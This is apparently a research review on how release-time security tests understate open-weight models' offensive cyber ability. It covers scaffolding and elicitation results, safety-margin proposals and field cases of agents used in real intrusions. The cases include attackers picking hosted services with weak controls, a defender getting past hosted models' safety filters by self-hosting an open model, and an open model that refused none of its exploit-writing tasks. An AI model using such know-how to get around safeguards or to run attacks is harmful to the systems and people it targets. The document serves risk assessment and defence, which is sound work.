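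Even then, the published figures measure how long open models took to match earlier closed models, while planning requires a forecast of when an open model will match today's closed frontier. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with a score of 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. The lag for a score of 368 will be known only when an open model reaches that score. If open models are falling further behind, past lags will understate the wait.

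## Release-time tests compared with later agent tests

A security test that gives a model no tools can miss most of what it can do. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 out of 1 on a set of exploitation exercises when it had to answer immediately, and 0.71 when it could use a debugger and run code. GPT-4 Turbo is a closed model, and very few such comparisons exist for open-weight models. In coding, published scores usually overstate ability instead. Developers report results from good scaffolds, and outside testers often measure lower scores.

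### What a fair comparison requires

To measure how much a release-time test understated a model's ability, a tester has to run the same weights on the same tasks with the same scoring, first in the developer's setup and then in a better one. Suppose a developer reports that a model solves 10% of one set of tasks, and a year later an outside group reports that an updated version solves 40% of another set. The 30-point difference may come from a better scaffold, new training or easier tasks, and readers cannot tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed.

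Later tests of the same model on the same tasks tend to change the scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts all at once, and each can have a large effect on the results. For example, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on security tasks more than tripled when testers raised its token budget. A developer who uses an excellent scaffold but stops every attempt early can still greatly underestimate a model's ability.

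Open weights should make fair comparisons easier. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can test exactly what the developer released, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw an old version. The released weights also stay fixed, so the model cannot have memorised solutions published after its release. A later scaffold with web access could still find those solutions, so the tester has to block access to them.

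Heckel (2024) complains in *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* that researchers typically build their own attack scenarios and do not share them, which makes it hard to repeat tests or compare results.

### Exploitation exercises with and without a debugger

Project Zero, Google's team for finding software vulnerabilities, came close to a fair comparison when it reran some of the tests from Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). In the original tests, models had to exploit small programs with planted flaws. The programs were randomly generated, so no model could have memorised the solutions. The models included GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama 3 70B and Code Llama. Most scored zero on the buffer overflow exercises, in which the model has to supply an input that overruns its allotted memory. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely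 to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, argued that the test was unrealistically hard. It gave the model a program's source code and demanded one answer in a fixed format. The model could not reason in writing first or run the program to check a guess. Their own system, Naptime, gave the model up to 16 steps per attempt and four tools:

- a code browser, which displays a function and the places that use it
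- a Python interpreter, for calculations and for building precise inputs
- a debugger, which shows the state of the program while it runs
- a reporter, which submits an answer to an automatic check

The table shows average scores on the buffer overflow exercises, where a full solution earns 1 and a partial solution earns 0.5. In the columns with 20 attempts, only the best attempt counts.

| Model | No tools, 1 attempt | No tools, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
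|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score by 0.69, while allowing 19 more attempts without tools added only 0.18. Glazunov and Brand describe an improvement of up to 20 times over Meta's published results, based on Meta's score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo and the perfect score the model reached in Naptime after several attempts. With 20 attempts in both setups, the improvement is fivefold.

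Some of GPT-4 Turbo's gain may come from reasoning rather than from the tools. Naptime let the model reason before it answered, and Glazunov and Brand did not test reasoning without tools.

Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts also rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added a sentence to the prompt stating that the program contained a vulnerability to exploit. Neither the original prompt nor Naptime's had included this information.

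### Separating tools, attempts and steps

In a second set of exercises, the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts, but many of these exercises had an unintended easy solution. Its score fell to 0.55 after Glazunov and Brand removed that solution.

Adding a tool that detects memory errors more reliably raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-answer score on the corrected exercises from 0.12 to 0.26, although the model's abilities had not changed. The next table uses this detector throughout.

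| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Naptime alone added 0.06, and so did the extra attempts alone. Together they added 0.29, so more than half of that gain required both. A developer who tested each change separately would have concluded that neither mattered much. The combination probably helped more because a model without tools makes similar guesses each time, while a model with tools can test a different idea in each attempt.

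Longer attempts also helped. On the original version of these exercises, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 with 20 attempts of up to 16 steps. Doubling the attempts raised its score to 0.68, while doubling the step limit raised it to 0.76.

The published results cover only four models, all closed, so they do not show how much Meta's test understated Llama 3 70B. Glazunov and Brand also tried Mistral's models but left them out because the multi-step agent did not work reliably with Mistral's service. Llama 3 70B's gain might have been small, since GPT-3.5 Turbo improved little on the buffer overflow exercises. Glazunov and Brand attribute this partly to smaller models' difficulty in chaining tool calls. Llama 3's context window of 8,000 tokens would have been another handicap.

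### Meta's tests of Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released the much larger Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, a month after Project Zero published its results. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) describe the accompanying security tests in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. They ran the exploitation exercises again without tools, and Llama 3.1 405B scored about 22% higher than GPT-4 Turbo. They acknowledged that Naptime had shown how much tools could help and planned to explore this later.

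Meta also tested for uplift, which its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), defines as the risk a new technology adds beyond existing ones such as web search. In the experiment, 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour on a hacking challenge without the model and then an hour on a similar challenge with it. With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more stages and the experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants used the model as a chatbot, so the experiment measured the value of its advice rather than its ability as an agent.

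Meta also tested Llama 3 70B and 405B as agents that could issue Linux commands, read the results and try to break into a Windows server with known vulnerabilities. In 85 runs, the models found network services and sometimes identified a vulnerability, but every attempt to exploit one failed. Wan and colleagues judged the risk of autonomous attacks to be low, but warned that users who put more work into prompts, retrieval, fine-tuning or an agent framework might do better.

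Heckel completed a test of the same model about three weeks later and reached a different result. The agent used a simple ReAct loop with a network scanner, a terminal and a standard penetration-testing program. Its terminal session stayed open between commands, so the model could work with interactive programs. Heckel criticises Meta's scaffold for lacking this feature, because the model had to specify a complicated action in one command and errors were harder to trace.

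The targets were nine easy practice machines from the training site Hack The Box, and each model had three attempts at each machine. The table shows results over all 27 attempts per model.

| Model | Weights | Attempts that gained access | Machines accessed at least once | Attempts that gained administrator access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 8 | 5 of 9 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | open | 15 | 7 of 9 | 8 |
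| GPT-4o | closed | 17 | 6 of 9 | 11 |

Heckel concludes that the newest open-weight models were on par with a leading closed model. This conclusion is reasonable for Mistral Large 2 at gaining access, but Llama 3.1 405B succeeded less than half as often as GPT-4o.

The same model had no successful exploits in Meta's scaffold but several in Heckel's, which suggests that Meta's test missed some ability. But the two tests used different targets, so their results can't be used to calculate how much it missed. Heckel chose machines that suited the agent's tools and used two of them to improve the agent. On the other seven, Llama gained access in 4 of 21 attempts. The model may also have seen the machines' public solution guides in training.

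In Phung and colleagues' experiment, VulnBot raised Llama 3.1 405B's AutoPenBench score by 20 points. This is a better-controlled estimate of what a scaffold could add to the model, but Meta did not use AutoPenBench in its release-time tests.

### How much later improvements add

Davidson and colleagues' estimates of equivalent training compute rest on a ratio that they call the "compute-equivalent gain":

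*C*′ / *C*

where *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C*′ is the compute needed to match its improved score without the improvement. If a tool raises a model's score from 30% to 45%, and reaching 45% without the tool would take five times as much training compute, the gain is 5. For a method that generated 100 solutions to each maths problem and had a verifier choose one, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 26.

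The measure works poorly for agent scaffolds because a language model without tools cannot run commands, so no amount of extra training would let it match an agent on a task that depends on them. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent designs instead, but few suitable results existed in 2023. They also expect diminishing returns when users combine several improvements, so multiplying the separate gains would probably overstate the total.

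METR (2024) measured the gains directly by testing several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, research questions and a few security exercises. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point more tokens no longer helped.

| Version of GPT-4 | Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's post-training | basic, with a shell and Python | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | basic, with a shell and Python | 30% ± 6 |
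| June 2023 release | METR's most elaborate agent | 38% ± 6 |

Post-training, the instruction-following and other training that comes after a model's main training run, added about 25 points. That was similar to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's work on the agent added 8 points. It included better prompts, tools for browsing and editing files, and a reward model that chose among eight actions at every step. This 8-point gain was not statistically significant, and if the errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

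Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the LangChain software library, did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent when running the same model. A tester who downloads a well-known scaffold may therefore underestimate a model.

METR tentatively concludes that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once a developer has competently trained the model for agent work. This is some reassurance about models tested after that training, but METR still expected substantial room for improvement. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and thought it might get much stronger results with full access to the weights. Users of open-weight models have that access, and Wei and colleagues relied on it for part of their low-budget work on a Qwen agent.

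In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the advantage of the best external scaffolds over a minimal ReAct agent on SWE-bench peaked in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed. AISI cannot tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or scaffold builders need time to catch up with new models. The comparison covers frontier models in general and gives no separate trend for open-weight ones.

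### Ways to set a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer. To apply it, a developer first tests the model with the best available tools and scaffolds and treats the result as a lower bound on what users could achieve.

Davidson and colleagues cite a rule that Anthropic adopted in 2023 as an example of a buffer. Anthropic counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered a threshold reached if the model passed half of the tasks. The low required success rate allows for users who make repeated attempts. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, a user who can reliably recognise success has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts.

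Davidson and colleagues add that developers may need a smaller margin if they monitor how people use a model and can restrict dangerous improvements. This applies only to closed models, so an open-weight developer needs the full margin at release.

METR (2024) proposes adjusting the measured score itself in an example protocol for testing autonomous AI systems. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take 1 to 4 minutes, and each level covers times four times as long as the one before, up to 256 hours. The developer adds up the average success rates for the levels to get *L*, and converts the total into a horizon in hours:

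*H* = 4ᴸ / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds at 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks in the first five levels and none in the last two. *L* is then 3.34, and the horizon *H* is about 1.7 hours. (This calculation differs from the 50% time horizon that METR adopted later.) Suppose the developer expects better tools to raise the success rate from 50% to 75% at the fourth level and from 10% to 35% at the fifth. *L* rises by 0.5 to 3.84, and *H* doubles to 3.4 hours. The developer compares this adjusted horizon with the safety threshold.

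The size of the adjustment depends on the decision. METR says the adjustment for an open release must allow for further fine-tuning by users. It judges whether a developer has done enough elicitation by whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the model's score. METR's only measurement to guide the adjustment is its rough estimate from GPT-4, so developers still have to guess how much a new open-weight model might gain.

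### Recent open-weight releases

OpenAI tested the gpt-oss models more demandingly before releasing them in August 2025. It estimated worst-case capability by training gpt-oss-120b further on dangerous tasks, with web browsing for biology and a coding environment for security exercises. The trained model performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model in both areas. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the trained model came within 1.2 points of OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that other leading open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add to the biological capabilities of open-weight models.

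This kind of test accounts for the training and tools that downloaders can add after release. It still depends on the scaffolds and training methods available in 2025, so the "worst case" is an estimate that future users might exceed.

Z.ai published much less about security when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI reports that Z.ai gave no results for cyber capability or safeguards. CAISI's assessment, dated about three weeks after the release, put GLM-5.2's cyber capability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Because there is no release-time score to compare with this result, the understatement cannot be measured in points.

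CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused less often as an agent than as a chatbot. The model refused most of 30 written requests for help with clearly malicious activity, but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks it was given from ExploitBench. The agent tasks did not state a malicious purpose, which probably explains much of the difference. A developer who tested only written requests would have missed this behaviour.

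Z.ai did more for GLM-5.3, conducting a two-week safety evaluation before releasing the weights and publishing ExploitGym results. Those results include GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Raising the time limit from two hours to six increased the number of tasks GLM-5.2 solved by about a third. This is a rare comparison using the same open weights and tasks, although it measures the effect of more time rather than a better scaffold.

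Moonshot's Kimi K3 also had outside cyber testing, by UK AISI and CAISI, before its weights became public. These releases are too few to establish a trend across open-weight developers, but they show that agent tests before release are feasible.

### Why coding scores differ from cyber scores

Developers have a commercial reason to show a model's coding ability at its best, so they usually test it as an agent, often in a scaffold that suits it. They gain less from searching for the setup that produces a high cyber score, because such a score may alarm regulators or delay a release.

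Z.ai reported no cyber scores for GLM-5.2 but described its coding capability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at similar token use. On CAISI's PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. PortBench is only one measure of coding, and GLM-5.2 might have scored higher with Z.ai's preferred scaffold, but the result gives no evidence that Z.ai understated the model's coding ability.

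CAISI also scored two other open-weight models, V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, lower on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their developers did. Later tests do not always show more capability, and gpt-oss-120b's low score in mini-SWE-agent is the most extreme example.

Published coding scores can also be an early sign of security risk. Bhatt and colleagues found that models with stronger general coding skills did better on their exploitation exercises, and Z.ai saw cyber capability rise along with its agent training. Leaving out cyber results is therefore a more serious omission when a developer reports a large improvement in agentic coding.

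### Elicitation requirements before release

Under the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, signatories should use state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate models that may pose systemic risks. They should try to minimise under-elicitation, for example by adapting the scaffold, tools and computing budget. Their elicitation should at least match what relevant malicious users could do, and they should test the model with tools and scaffolds that match those they expect people to use with it. By this standard, a single written answer would be a poor test of a model intended for agent work.

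The code refers to malicious users without specifying which ones a developer should have in mind. Zhang argues that developers often leave this assumption vague and proposes that they specify six attributes before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These choices affect the test because a novice with a small budget might run a downloaded agent a few times, while a well-funded group could fine-tune the model, build a specialised scaffold and pay for thousands of attempts.

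Time matters especially for open-weight models, because a test that matches what malicious users can do on release day leaves out tools that appear later.

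## Reports of open-model agents in real use

Software developers, security teams and attackers use open-weight models in agents. Reports of this use show that some combinations of model and scaffold work well enough that people rely on them for real jobs, which a benchmark score cannot show.

The reports can't provide a success rate because nobody counts all the failures. Companies have a reason to publish their agents' successes but usually don't report the failures. Attackers rarely publish anything, so most known cases involve attackers who made a mistake or got caught. People also rarely do the same real job with both an open and a closed model, so field reports are a poor basis for comparing the two.

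### Coding traffic on OpenRouter

The best usage data comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenRouter records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. Open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic by late 2025. More than half of the open-weight tokens went to roleplay and storytelling, and roughly 15 to 20% went to programming. Across all models, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year, and closed models handled most of that work.

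These shares imply that open-weight models handled about a tenth of the programming tokens. Programming on open models made up 5 to 7% of all traffic (a third of 15 to 20%), while programming on all models made up half. The estimate is rough because the shares cover slightly different periods. Open models may have done less than a tenth of the work, since some of them need more tokens per task, as the SWE-rebench results showed.

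Some of this traffic evidently came from agents. Programming requests often contained more than 20,000 input tokens, and the model called a tool in a growing share of all requests. Developers supplied tools to newer models, including Z.ai's open-weight GLM 4.5. But the records don't show whether any agent finished its job. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the prompts or answers, and their task categories come from an automatic classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of requests.

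Open-weight models have since gained a much larger share. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz puts it at 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in a later snapshot covering all uses, not just coding. Neither figure covers the whole market, because OpenRouter's data exclude models that people run on their own machines, which are mostly small open-weight ones, and requests that customers send directly to companies such as Anthropic.

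### Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in

In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open-weight models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security team used other agents to work out what had happened. The log of the attacker's actions contained more than 17,000 events. The team first tried to analyse it with leading models from commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

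Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company. The model's agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials that the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. It now advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

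The team chose GLM-5.2 because they could use it for this job. The closed models never did the analysis, so nobody knows whether they would have done better. Hugging Face also gives no error rate for the agents and does not say how much of their work people had to correct.

Hugging Face refers to several closed models, while Fortune (2026) reports that the team tried one unnamed model from a leading US company. Hugging Face did not know in July which model had powered the attack, but in August Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described the breach as involving OpenAI's models. The incident is therefore an example of an open-weight agent used for defence, not attack.

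### Z.ai's register of vulnerabilities

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai opened a public register of security flaws that it credits to its GLM models. The register, *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger"), listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, with 107 rated critical and 990 rated high. Only 53, about 2%, were public. Keeping the rest private gives maintainers time to fix the flaws before attackers learn about them, but outsiders can check very few of the findings. The public entries include flaws in the Linux kernel, FreeBSD and Apple's Safari browser.

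Much of the work came from outside Z.ai. The IT firm Noze, in an article also called *GLM-5.3*, found that the security company Clouditera submitted 1,364 of the findings, or 56%, and that laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted another 537. Noze argues that these are the results of a disclosure programme, not of a model. That seems right, because the totals do not separate what the model found by itself from what experts found with its help. Z.ai also released the weights of GLM-5.3 eleven days after the register opened, so any original entries found with that model were found before outsiders could download it.

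The register's totals do not include false alarms, which can take up most of the effort in this kind of work. Noze cites a search from the paper on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, in which agents produced 759 program crashes and manual review confirmed only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. If Z.ai's partners had a similar ratio, people did a lot of checking.

Z.ai also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. An agent might do better in that setting than on a benchmark, because maintainers can tell it more about the code. On CyberGym, GPT-4.1 in OpenHands reproduced 3.45% of the known flaws with the least information about them and 17.12% with the most.

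Anthropic keeps a similar register for its closed Claude models. It had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). This total isn't directly comparable with Z.ai's 53, because Anthropic counts reports sent privately to maintainers, while Z.ai's figure counts flaws that have been made public. Without the number of searches, their cost and the share of false alarms, the registers can't show which company's models are better at finding flaws.

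### LAMEHUG and PromptLock

Two malicious programs discovered in 2025 used open-weight models, but only one came from real attackers. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) describes LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found in emails to government bodies. The program collected documents and information about the infected computer. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

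LAMEHUG sent pre-written descriptions to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and ran the commands that the model returned, according to CERT-UA's account in The Hacker News (2025). MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack methods, describes these as one-line commands. The accounts don't mention LAMEHUG returning results to the model to get a next step, so it was not an agent. Since the requests never changed, its developers could probably have written the commands themselves. They also used Qwen through Hugging Face's service instead of running their own copy, so Hugging Face could have cut them off.

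The security company ESET (2025) announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware, software that locks or steals a victim's files for money. PromptLock used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned two days later that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University. ESET had found no attack that used it.

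The prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) was much closer to an agent than LAMEHUG. Its four phases run in an order fixed in advance, much like the steps Agentless uses for software repairs. Within a phase, the model writes code, the program runs it, and another model call checks the result and returns corrections if the code failed. The researchers tested this loop only in controlled environments and assumed that the attacker already had access to the computer. Their work is evidence that open-weight models can keep such a loop going, but not that criminals have used one.

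### Multi-step attacks in 2026

By 2026, at least one attacker was using an open-weight model as a full agent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the files of a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran DeepSeek in the open-source scaffold Hermes Agent. In a session on 7 May, the agent looked for systems with a known vulnerability and tried to exploit one of those systems. When that failed, it researched other vulnerabilities, chose a more widely used product and found three systems running vulnerable versions. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the attacker after the initial task.

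The agent did not break into any of its targets. Working by hand, the same attacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. These results are not directly comparable, because the agent and the attacker targeted different products. Unit 42 considers the agent's failure narrow, since it could have broken into systems with weaker settings. But a login requirement stopped the second attempt, and such requirements are common, so an agent with these limits might have to search many systems to find one it could enter.

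The attacker used DeepSeek's own service rather than a private copy of the weights, so DeepSeek could have refused the requests or closed the account. Unit 42 suspects that the attacker chose the service because its controls were weak. The attacker also appears to have tried OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was connected to the campaign.

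A more successful attack took more than 2,500 personnel records from Taiwan's government. The Israeli security company Dream found that the attackers had combined Hermes with OpenClaw, another open-source scaffold, in a system that could change its approach without human help. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* calls the models open source but doesn't name them. It names only the scaffolds, which can also run closed models, so the case is weaker evidence about open-weight models than the DeepSeek one. Dream said that building the system took careful tuning, which suggests that the attackers were not beginners. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, neither Dream nor Taiwan has formally identified the attackers.

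Investigators learned about both operations from exposed files. Hermes Agent had accidentally made the DeepSeek user's whole working directory public, and Dream found an online archive of almost 1,400 files from the Taiwan attack. More careful attackers would be much less likely to appear in such reports, and their results may have been better or worse.

### RAND's test of novices and agents

Experiments make it easier to study whether an agent lets an unskilled person carry out an attack. The US research organisation RAND first gave CTF tasks to novices and to technical users, some of whom had a background in security. They had up to eight hours and could ask leading chatbots from August 2025 for help. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and the participants almost never solved the harder tasks.

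In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every task, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

No novices took part in this second test, so RAND inferred its conclusion about them from how little the researchers had to do. That inference is reasonable for people who can install Claude Code. But RAND replaced 2025 models in a chat window with 2026 models in an agent, so the effect of the scaffold can't be separated from that of the model. In at least one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had left on the target, which made its run faster and cheaper.

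Claude Code was running closed models, so the results apply only indirectly to open-weight ones. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, and GLM models can run in Claude Code, so GLM-5.2 could probably solve many of RAND's tasks with equally simple prompts. It might fail some, because CTF tasks can require long stretches of programming and GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private coding test. Rerunning the tasks with GLM-5.2 would settle the question at low cost.

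A novice would also need somewhere to run the model. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, so its weights take up roughly 377 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Noze describes software that runs it with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the weights from disk, but this is slower, and the delay adds up because an agent may need hundreds of model calls. Most novices would find it easier to pay for a hosted copy, which gives the host a chance to notice and stop them. Novices could avoid that oversight by running a smaller model on their own hardware, but it would be less likely to solve the harder tasks.

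RAND expects that unskilled people will be able to attack many real systems that lack security updates "very soon, if not now". But CTF tasks have no active defenders and always contain a flaw that the agent can exploit. Even with an experienced operator, the DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 studied failed against real systems with known vulnerabilities, because the systems' settings blocked the attacks it tried.
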